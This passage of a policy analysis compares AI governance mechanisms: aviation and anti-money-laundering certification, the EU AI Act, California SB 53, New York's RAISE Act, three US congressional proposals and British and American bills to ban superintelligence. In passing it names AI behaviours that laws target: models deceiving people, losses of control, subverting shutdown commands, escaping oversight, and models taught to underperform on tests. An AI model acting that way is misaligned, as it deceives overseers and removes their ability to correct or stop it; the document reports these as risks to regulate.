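ICAO also audits how well each government supervises its airlines, airports and air traffic control, and publishes the results. It cannot ground aircraft, but it often helps governments improve their supervision. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, for example, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there.

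Individual countries impose the penalties for falling short of ICAO standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, assesses for itself whether other countries' regulators meet the standards. It puts countries that pass in Category 1 and the rest in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can usually keep their existing American routes but not add new ones. Under a policy published in the Federal Register (2022), the FAA freezes a country's service at current levels as soon as it notifies the country of a safety concern and a coming reassessment.

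Malaysia had been in Category 1 since 2003, but the FAA downgraded it to Category 2 after a reassessment in 2019. A Category 2 rating can reflect a shortage of trained staff, poor records or weak inspections. Malaysia was back in Category 1 by April 2025, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025).

Mexico is now trying to avoid the same penalty. American auditors found 21 gaps that it must fix by December 2026, according to The Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (2026). El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026) reports that Mexico keeps its Category 1 rating until a final decision due in February 2027. To prevent a downgrade, Mexico is giving its aviation authority more money and 100 new employees, according to *FAA-Herabstufung* on the trade site airliners.de. The threat of losing future routes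 was apparently enough to prompt this. Certified countries could likewise start by freezing new chip sales to a country with weak AI regulation, which would be easier to agree on than a complete ban.

Two thirds of the authorities in the first assessments had deficiencies, but by 2022, 90 per cent of rated countries were in Category 1. The FAA cites this change as evidence that the programme works. However, it also removes countries from the list after two years without relevant flights or contact, so the figures may exclude some countries that never improved.

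Trager and colleagues also point out that airline accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft presumably explain much of that improvement.

### Public lists for weak money-laundering laws

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has changed national laws without a treaty. The G7 governments set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. Its 40 recommendations cover topics such as which acts countries should criminalize and how banks should check their customers. The recommendations are not legally binding, but most of the world's governments have promised to follow them.

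Officials from other countries check each government's laws against the 40 recommendations and separately judge whether the government achieves 11 practical outcomes, such as convicting money launderers. FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" and monitors their progress. It puts the worst cases on a "black list" and can call on its members to restrict dealings with them.

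Banks and investors treat a listed country as riskier, so its government has a financial reason to change the law. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that a grey listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. This suggests that certification might have some effect even before governments imposed trade bans, if investors avoided data centres in uncertified countries.

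The share of countries that complied with the recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. The increase shows that governments passed laws, but it doesn't show whether money laundering fell, and Trager and colleagues caution that the amount of laundering is very hard to measure. Governments have often done more to pass laws than to enforce them. According to FATF's 2022 figures, about half of the countries had adequate laws for identifying the real owners of companies, but only about one in ten applied them effectively.

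AI auditors would likewise need to test results separately. They could ask how many data centres a regulator had inspected and whether it had ever refused a licence. They could also arrange for a cooperating company to file false compute figures and see whether the regulator noticed.

FATF has had less success with powerful countries. In 2016 it gave the United States its lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but did not put the country on a list. Congress passed a law to address the problem about four years later, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

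### Shutting out the United States or China

Certification faces the same difficulty. Mexico's airlines need the American market far more than the United States needs Mexican airlines, but few countries could do without American AI or Chinese manufactured goods. A ban on everything made with American AI would cover a large part of world trade, because so many companies now use AI to write software or design products.

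A ban on chip exports would not work equally well against the United States and China. The United States depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch chipmaking machines, but Taiwan and the Netherlands depend on American military protection and are unlikely to cut it off. China already faces American export controls and is building its own chip industry, so it would have less to lose. Aviation offers little evidence on how a rival of similar power would respond, since China was in Category 1 in April 2025. Russia was in Category 2, but its airlines had already lost access to American airspace because of the war in Ukraine, so the rating had little effect on them.

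Supporters can reply that the United States and China would be founders of the system, not its targets. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could agree on the first standards and use their markets to draw in everyone else. Scholefield and colleagues think their treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective, and expect other countries to follow if both adopt trade restrictions. This is a persuasive account of why smaller countries would join, but it does not explain why either power would obey the rules once inside, since each would know that the other could hardly risk expelling it.

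Trager and colleagues recognise that the major powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear energy. They suggest that a smaller group of friendly countries could start without the others, because they would agree faster and share more information. If that group left out China, it could raise standards among its members but could not stop a race with Chinese developers.

Certification would therefore be more useful as an addition to an agreement between the United States and China than as a substitute for one. The two governments could negotiate limits and inspections for each other, then use certification to extend the limits to other countries. A French company, for example, would then be supervised by a French regulator rather than by American and Chinese inspectors.

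Even a willing coalition would have trouble enforcing an import ban. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but anyone can download a published model and use it without saying where it came from. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules are probably a smaller obstacle, since they allow trade restrictions that are necessary to protect life or that a state considers essential to its security. WTO judges have weighed the importance of a restriction's aim, how much the restriction helps achieve it, how much trade it blocks, and whether a milder measure would work. Trager and colleagues expect certification to pass this test if it reduces the risks. A losing country could still delay the outcome for years by appealing, because the WTO's appeals body has not functioned since 2019.

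### The exemption for military AI

Trager and colleagues designed certification only for civilian AI. They exclude systems built "under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence, but they write that the distinction depends on how people use the technology. If an army adopts a company's general-purpose model, the model would be civilian based on who built it, but perhaps military based on its use. Negotiators would have to choose between these two tests, because the leading companies already sell to armed forces.

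The proposal exempts military AI for practical reasons. Private companies were building most of the advanced models, and in 2022 they invested about $47 billion in AI in the United States, while the federal government invested about $3 billion. Arms control is also slow, and Trager and colleagues did not want civilian rules to wait for it. They hope that inspectors will develop methods on civilian AI that governments can later adapt to military systems.

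The exemption would match many existing laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that AI rules frequently exempt defence and national security, as the EU's AI Act does for systems made exclusively for those purposes.

 The exempt programmes often operate under unpublished rules, so foreign auditors could not easily tell whether any rules existed.

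The military exemption could defeat the purpose of a limit on training, because a government could move a forbidden training run to a military data centre and keep its certificate. The conditional treaty would ideally cover military models too, but its institutes would then need access to some of the world's most secret computers. A more modest rule would require each country to declare how many advanced chips its armed forces and intelligence agencies hold, so that others could at least see whether the exempt programmes had enough chips to exceed the limit.

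## Frontier AI laws in Europe and the United States: how far they match

National regulators could carry out a treaty only with the powers their own laws give them. The most developed laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They require similar documents from developers but apply to different models, and none limits the size of the models a company may train.

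### What the three laws require

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break them. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act describes these duties only broadly, so a voluntary code of practice sets out in detail what developers should do. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow SB 53 more closely. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

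| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Company size test | None | Revenue above $500 million a year for the main duties | Same as California |
| Safety document | Framework and a report on each model, sent to the regulator | Published framework and a report on each model | Much the same as California |
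| Incidents to report | Deaths, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure, serious security breaches | Catastrophic harm, some thefts and losses of control, some deception by a model | Similar to California |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
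| Regulator | The Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services, with the attorney general enforcing | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with the attorney general enforcing |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The three laws agree most on how developers should manage risk. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, all nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. Nearly all also require developers to protect a model's weights from theft. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone copying the model would need them.

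European and Californian rules match much less closely on what counts as an incident. California law treats stolen weights as a reportable incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. Under the European code, a developer must report a serious security breach within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model and kept the copy secret, the developer would have to report the theft to European regulators but not to California's. A treaty would need the European rule, because the other parties would want to know about the theft before anybody used the model.

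The penalties also differ greatly. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a European fine of up to €300 million, but a fine of at most $1 million for a single violation in California. A $1 million fine would not deter a company from a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but California's law requires only disclosure, so its fines don't need to deter training.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside audits, but legislators removed the requirement before the final text. Illinois kept it in SB 315, which its legislature approved in 2026. The European code requires outside evaluation but makes exceptions, for instance when a developer cannot find qualified experts. Without audits, a regulator in one country would have little basis for trusting a safety report from another.

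### One model under three laws

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sells access to it in Europe and the United States. This is five times the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so EU law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the run will pass the threshold, which may be before training ends. It can argue that the model is not dangerous enough to qualify. If that fails, it must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. It must also meet the technical documentation and copyright duties that apply to all general-purpose models.

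The same model is at half the threshold in California and New York, so the company does not have to give either state a safety report on it, even if the company also has a larger model that both laws cover. But both states count later training towards the total. Another 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the state duties would then apply.

One report could serve several laws only in that case. The company could write a single framework and model report to the European code's standard, send the full version to the AI Office, and publish a redacted version that also contained everything California and New York require. For incidents, it could keep one file, send a first notice by the earliest deadline that applied, and add details later. It would still have to file in three places, because no regulator has to accept a copy filed with another. Signing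 the code is also optional, and Meta declined, so a company could write its European report in a different form.

California allows a substitute only for incident reporting. Its Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as the state's, and a developer can then comply with that rule instead. The provision covers only federal rules, so California could use it to accept a treaty's reporting format only if a federal agency adopted the format first.

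The EU and California may even count a model's training compute differently. The Commission's guidelines include the compute used to generate synthetic training data. SB 53 counts the original training run and later modifications but does not mention synthetic data. A company that used a lot of synthetic data could therefore correctly report different totals for the same model to the two regulators.

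The difference in thresholds greatly affects how many models the laws cover. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI, which tracks AI models, that only three models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP as of May 2026, and about fifteen more fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The real numbers are probably higher because many developers no longer publish their training compute. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, falls below both thresholds.

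### Who can change the threshold

The Commission's power to change the AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold is much like a power to change a treaty's technical annex. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a regulation that the EU's legislature has authorised in advance. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments vote, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments. No single government can block the change or opt out of it.

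This resembles tacit acceptance in shipping, except that states cannot opt out, so it is closer to a binding majority vote. The EU's governments accepted it because they already share a legislature and a court. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power altogether, a safeguard that few treaties have. The power lasts five years at a time and renews automatically unless either opposes the renewal.

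The Commission received the power to change the threshold in August 2024 and had not used it by June 2026, when CSIS's comparison ends. If efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by a factor of about 7.5 over those 22 months. A model that would have needed 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2024 could then have been trained with about 1.3 × 10²⁴, too little to trigger the presumption.

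One reason for the inaction may be that the act does not clearly call for a lower threshold. It defines systemic risk mainly by comparison with the most advanced models and requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art. As the leading models improve, this requirement could justify raising the threshold so that the rules cover only the new leaders. A treaty meant to prevent a particular danger would need a fixed standard, because a model that could help someone build a biological weapon does not become safer when better models exist.

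The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold, using criteria in an annex to the act such as the model's size, test results and number of users. It can change those criteria by delegated act too. Designation avoids the problem New York had with distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released one in January 2025, the New York bill included a special rule for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. Legislators removed the rule, which, according to CSIS, developers could have escaped by making small, powerful models some other way.

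California's procedure is slower because only the legislature can change the law's definitions, including the compute threshold. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change them, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, which would give it a reason to recommend a treaty's threshold. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general propose adding smaller developers, but adding them would also have required a new law.

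New York's threshold is also in its statute. Legislators in both states thus kept control over which companies the law covers, but they must pass a bill to update the threshold whenever training methods improve. The European procedure shows that a legislature can delegate this decision and keep a veto. However, the Commission's record so far suggests that a regulator that can act quickly may still leave a threshold unchanged, so an AI treaty should require a decision by a set date, or lower the threshold automatically if nobody decides.

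### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals for a federal law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
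| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Main control | Transparency and outside assessment, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Binding safety standards |
| Limits on development | None | None | Yes, if the regulator requires them |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

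The FRONTIER Act has gone through several versions. Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. It included standards for international cooperation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In July they introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

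The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), used California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and would have let the regulator raise it but not lower it. The regulator would have had to review the threshold at least every two years, taking account of more efficient training methods, which are a reason to lower it. At the threefold rate, a developer could match the abilities of today's 10²⁶ models with 10²⁵ FLOP in about 25 months, and the regulator could not bring the new model under the law. Any increase would have waited at least 180 days before taking effect, a delay that serves little purpose when a rule is being loosened, because companies need time to prepare mainly for stricter rules.

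Other parts of the July bill were more flexible. The regulator would have set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks within 180 days and reviewed them every year. It would also have licensed the organisations that assess the largest developers, and could have revoked a licence if technical progress made an organisation's methods obsolete. A treaty's technical body could similarly withdraw approval from inspection methods that technical progress has made obsolete.

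Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. A company could still train a model and use it internally without a licence. This is a serious gap for a treaty, because the company could use the unreleased model to speed up its own AI research.

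The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a treaty would require. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of Britain's AI institute, could impose limits on how fast models' capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models".

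Compute is one of those inputs. Under a clause like this, CAISI could probably impose a treaty's training limit on American companies and lower it later without a vote in Congress. Because an American agency would set the limit, this approach would avoid most of the constitutional doubts raised in the methyl bromide case, especially if Congress named the treaty and set the range in which CAISI could act.

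The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed such a law only after the United States had signed a treaty, those months would be added to the time the treaty needed to enter into force. Passing it beforehand would let CAISI build its staff while diplomats negotiated.

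Hashim and colleagues describe no clause in any of the three proposals that would recognise a foreign regulator's tests or give effect to an international agreement. The July FRONTIER text required the larger developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate widely accepted international practices, and SB 53 has a similar requirement. A treaty's testing methods could reach companies through these requirements, although a company could comply by explaining why it had used very few of them.

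All three proposals are unlikely to pass in their present form. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### One federal standard or many state laws

Supporters of a single standard argue that companies should not have to follow up to fifty sets of rules for the same model. Rep. Scott Peters, a Democrat, made this case for the July bill in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress copy the common parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a federal law, then override the states. It calls this approach "reverse federalism".

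A treaty strengthens the case for federal law. American states cannot make treaties, and foreign governments would want one authority to be responsible for every American developer. California's attorney general, for example, could not make commitments to China about a data centre in Texas. States might also write different rules for counting compute or protecting secrets, which would make it harder for the federal government to file one accurate declaration.

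The objection is that Congress might remove state laws such as SB 53 before their federal replacements worked. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposal, points out that overriding the states is quick, whereas the new federal system would depend on tests and auditors that do not yet exist. Khan's solution is to sequence the changes, which Congress could do by keeping each state rule until the federal rule on the same subject is in operation.

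The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, says this applied to laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework on frontier safety so far but judged it harmful overall because it overrode these state laws. In September a coalition asked Senate leaders for binding federal standards that states could exceed, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). By December all three proposals would have left stronger state laws in force, although the FRONTIER Act still set no binding federal safety standards.

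US states have also been useful places to try out rules. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and its sponsor returned a year later with SB 53, a much less strict bill, which passed. New York then replaced its own thresholds with California's, which is better evidence of the states' usefulness than the general claim that they are laboratories.

A federal minimum that states can exceed would suit a treaty well enough. If California required more safety testing than the treaty does, no other party would be harmed. Congress would need to override state laws only where they could interfere with the treaty, for instance on how to measure compute or whether inspectors may see a company's records.

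### What a treaty could use, and what it would have to add

The common safety framework is the easiest part to reuse. Leading companies already write such documents, and regulators in Europe and the United States expect similar contents. CSIS attributes the similarity mainly to the same companies, researchers and campaign groups advising on all of the texts, and less to governments copying one another. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then helped lead work on the European code. Agreement between the EU and California is therefore a weaker precedent for agreement with China, whose officials mostly deal with different companies and advisers.

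Governments could also share incident reports under a treaty, and European law is better suited to this than California's. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU with which it has a confidentiality agreement. California's law allows state officials to pass incident reports to the federal government and other state bodies but does not mention foreign governments. Congress could address this by requiring developers to report incidents to a federal agency and allowing that agency to share an agreed summary abroad.

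The EU's two-week notice is the closest existing equivalent to declaring a training run under a treaty. A treaty version would have to cover military projects and every large run, including runs for models that a company never plans to sell in Europe. The notice rule also does not require companies to get the Commission's permission to train, so a regulator would learn of a dangerous run but could not use the rule to block it.

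None of the three enacted laws requires data centre owners to declare their chips. SB 1047 would have come closer by requiring operators of large computing clusters to check their customers' identities. CSIS reports that European negotiators never seriously considered such duties for computing providers, and the later American bills in its comparison dropped them. Without sales records or chip counts, inspectors would have little to check developers' reports against.

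Foreign inspectors would need new legislation as well. The SAFE AI Act would put American officials inside AI companies, and Congress could let foreign inspectors join them for particular checks. Congress passed a similar law in 1998, which admits OPCW inspectors to American chemical plants, with a warrant if the owner refuses. But that law also lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security. Other parties to an AI treaty could hardly accept the same exception, since an American president could apply it to almost any leading AI company.

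## Bills to ban superintelligence in Britain and the United States

The frontier AI laws in force in Europe and the United States let companies train models of any power if they manage and report the risks. Two bills from September 2026 would make it a crime to build superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced one in the House of Commons, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the other in Congress. Both would commit the government to seeking an international ban. The bills define superintelligence differently, so a company could face prosecution in one country for building a system that is legal in the other.

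### National bans as a first step

ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted the British bill, wants countries to ban superintelligence one at a time and then agree on a treaty. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, wrote the 2023 draft treaty that would ban AI above 10²⁴ FLOP. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes designing policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, and then informing everyone with a role in the democratic process. The group's *UK ASI Draft Bill* calls a domestic ban "a first step toward an international agreement".

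The ozone treaty offers some support for this order, because early national bans on CFCs probably made that treaty easier to reach. But differences between national rules may also have delayed the talks, so ControlAI's strategy works best if the national bans are similar.

The group has done most of its work in Britain. Since November 2024 it has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians, and more than 100 lawmakers support its campaign, according to ControlAI. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the group also helped Sobel write an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. In PoliticsHome in July 2026, Sobel called this power necessary but limited, because it would not settle what to do about systems more capable than the people guarding against them.

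ControlAI is working on similar bans with legislators in other countries, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The American bill has the same aim as the British one, but their texts differ so much that they probably did not come from a common draft.

In Canada and Germany, the group has campaign statements that politicians can endorse but that have no legal effect. The German one, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, calls protection from superintelligence a national security priority and lists one supporter, the Social Democrat Matthias David Mieves. It also urges Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime, apparently a line left over from the Canadian version, and the page invites members of the House of Lords to sign. The German campaign seems to be at an early stage.

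### The British bill

ControlAI wrote its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. Under the full draft, an AI system counts as superintelligence if it can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

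Since a developer might not know that a system had reached that point, the draft also controls three kinds of precursor:

- *Resources*, which must include computing power. Large suppliers would have to record who uses their chips, how much and for what purpose.
- *Skills*, initially cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology. A system has one of these skills only if it can use it without meaningful human direction.
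- *Accelerants*, initially the automation of AI research. Anyone who intentionally worked on this would commit an offence, whether or not it led to superintelligence.

Developing superintelligence would be a crime if done intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. The court would presume a substantial risk wherever someone's work had materially improved one of the listed skills, which would make recklessness considerably easier to prove. Neither good intentions nor following a voluntary safety code would be a defence. Individuals could receive life sentences, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The court would also order the model to be destroyed.

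The Home Secretary would run the system and could delegate enforcement to another public authority. The draft contains no compute threshold. It requires the Home Secretary to prescribe precautions, such as filtering training data, against improving the dangerous skills, and to review the reasoning behind them at least every six months. A limit on training compute could perhaps be one of these precautions, although the Home Secretary would have to show that it was proportionate. It would be safer to write the power to limit training compute into the bill.

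Most of the regulations would follow the negative procedure. They would normally take effect three weeks after the minister presented them, and stand unless either House annulled them within 40 days. Adding new skills would need votes in both Houses. This domestic form of tacit acceptance is much faster than any treaty procedure. In three weeks, a compute limit would become only about 7 per cent too high if training efficiency tripled each year, and about 17 per cent too high if it rose sixteenfold each year.

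In an emergency, the Home Secretary could order a company to stop an activity for up to six months if one of its systems was approaching a dangerous level of skill, even when the company had broken no rule. Britain could use this power to apply a treaty's emergency limit while it prepared regulations. Britain would need to act quickly, because such a limit would last only thirty days under MIRI's draft treaty.

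The draft's clause penalising companies that ignore the precautions refers to the wrong subsection, one about the minister's own reviews, so it is doubtful whether any penalty would apply. A similar error affects the vote needed to add new accelerants. A parliamentary committee could easily correct both.

One strength is that the ban would bind the Crown, meaning the government and its armed forces, whereas most AI rules exempt defence.

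### The American bill

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. According to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), the bill has two tests for superintelligence: whether a system beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and whether it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

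The bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that they would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

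This arrangement gives the department great control over timing. An administration that opposed the ban could staff the department quickly and write weak rules, while one that wanted a permanent halt could leave a few posts empty.

| | British bill, in ControlAI's draft | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Can seriously damage British security by defeating or evading the authorities | Exceeds humans in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
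| Precursors | Computing power, four dangerous skills, automated AI research | Help with designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, changing its own functions |
| Compute threshold | None | Pause at 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Regulator | Home Secretary | New Department of AI, advised by an expert board |
| Updating the rules | Regulations, some needing votes in both Houses | Rules issued by the department |
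| Maximum penalty for a person | Life in prison | 20 years in prison |
| Maximum penalty for a company | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover | "Corporate death penalty" |
| Reach abroad | Only work with a substantial part in Britain | Export controls and coordination with allies |
| International agreement | Minister must seek one, hold two ministerial meetings a year and report annually | Government must pursue one |

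The penalties for companies differ more than they may appear to. "Corporate death penalty" usually means dissolving a company or revoking its right to operate. Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Neither legislature can make its government succeed in negotiations. A British court could determine whether ministers had held the two meetings and published the report, but it would be unlikely to judge whether they had negotiated well. In the United States the president controls diplomacy, so an instruction from Congress to negotiate might have little force. The British draft is more useful for a future treaty because it lists what the agreement should contain, including inspections, limits on precursors and ways to induce other states to join.

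### One system under both bills

A hypothetical model matches skilled people at programming, medicine, law and most other office work but does not surpass them. It cannot resist shutdown, and the police or the army could stop anyone who misused it.

Under the American summary of 3 September, this imagined model is superintelligence, because the definition covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. But the press release Sen. Bernie Sanders's office issued the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass" human intelligence, and the bill introduced three weeks later also requires a system to exceed humans. Under that wording, the permanent ban would not cover the model, but it would still be subject to the pause and then the charter if it took 10²⁵ operations to train.

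The summary also covers a system that someone could "easily" modify to meet the definition. If the bill keeps that clause, the model might be banned after all, since its owner could perhaps make it outperform humans by letting it work longer on each problem.

Under the British draft, the imagined model would not count as superintelligence because it cannot defeat or evade the authorities, but its developer could still go to prison. A model that programs as well as a professional would probably be better than its predecessors at cyberattacks, and if the developer had set out to improve its skill at them, the draft would treat the work as facilitating superintelligence. Developing the model to carry out AI research with little human direction would also be an offence. But the ban on operating a system applies only to superintelligence, so a British company could lawfully use the model if someone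 had built it entirely abroad.

The British bill also covers some systems that the American bill might not. A specialised hacking system that could disable police and military networks but was useless at everything else would count as superintelligence under the British bill. It would fail the American bill's test of general ability, and would meet the other test only if it could disempower humanity.

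ControlAI's definitions also vary. Its amendment and its German statement describe systems that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability, and a system would presumably have to be able to do all three. *The Direct Institutional Plan* refers to systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* opens with another definition, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The imagined model does not meet any of these definitions.

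### What a common definition would cost

The easiest change would be for both countries to ban any system that meets either the British test or the American one. That would cover the hacking system in both countries. To cover the imagined model too, they would have to restore the words "match or exceed". That would also ban systems that could do a great deal of useful work and that the authorities could still control. The two countries would also have to decide which people and tasks to compare a system with, and today's models already outperform most people at many tasks.

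Both countries could instead adopt the British test, which would burden developers the least and leave the imagined model lawful in both. But, as with the definition in MIRI's draft, nobody could safely check whether a model met it, so prosecutors would depend on expert opinion about something that had never happened.

A technical annex could make the comparison with humans more exact. It might list a hundred tasks, record how well skilled people perform each one, and count a system as superintelligent if it outperformed them on at least eighty. A technical body would have to keep replacing the tasks, because developers could train models on them or teach models to underperform. Companies whose systems scored close to the threshold would contest every result, because a model's score depends partly on how testers set it up.

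A shared list of precursors looks more practical, because inspectors can test for these abilities without first agreeing on what intelligence is. The British and American lists both already include dangerous weapons and forms of deception or manipulation, and the American concern about systems that change their own functions resembles the British offence of automating AI research. The American summary also mentions unauthorised cyberattacks and subverting shutdown commands as capabilities that the new agency would remove.

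The list would have to set a limit for each ability. Casar describes the American bill as banning systems that display precursor characteristics, including the capacity to deceive humans, which existing models have. Stan describes one such characteristic, self-modification, more mildly as a warning sign. If a treaty banned every system with any of these abilities, it would ban much of the present industry, and security companies would lose tools that find weaknesses before criminals do. Drafters could avoid this by setting two levels for each ability in an annex, requiring reporting at the lower level and banning systems at the higher one. Both countries would then cover the imagined model if it could do AI research by itself, but not if it only excelled at medicine and law.

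The main articles would keep the general definition to cover cases the list missed, much as the chemical weapons treaty combines a general ban with schedules. Britain could bring changes to the annex into its law through regulations, and the American department could do the same through its rules if Congress gave it the power.

### Support in Parliament and the government's reply

More than 70 MPs and peers from several parties wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 11 September to support Sobel's bill (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They asked Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. The signatories make up only about one in twenty members of the two Houses, but it is unusual for so many senior politicians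 to sign a letter supporting a bill with such heavy criminal penalties.

The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. It is exploring other interventions, according to BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, a digest of The Guardian's report. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, October 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

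Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that British ministers have since added a clause to the cybersecurity bill that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, but would not ban superintelligence. On paper, the clause could cover a model that an American company built wholly in the United States, which Sobel's bill would not. Britain would still need the company's cooperation, or the threat of shutting it out of the British market, to inspect it.

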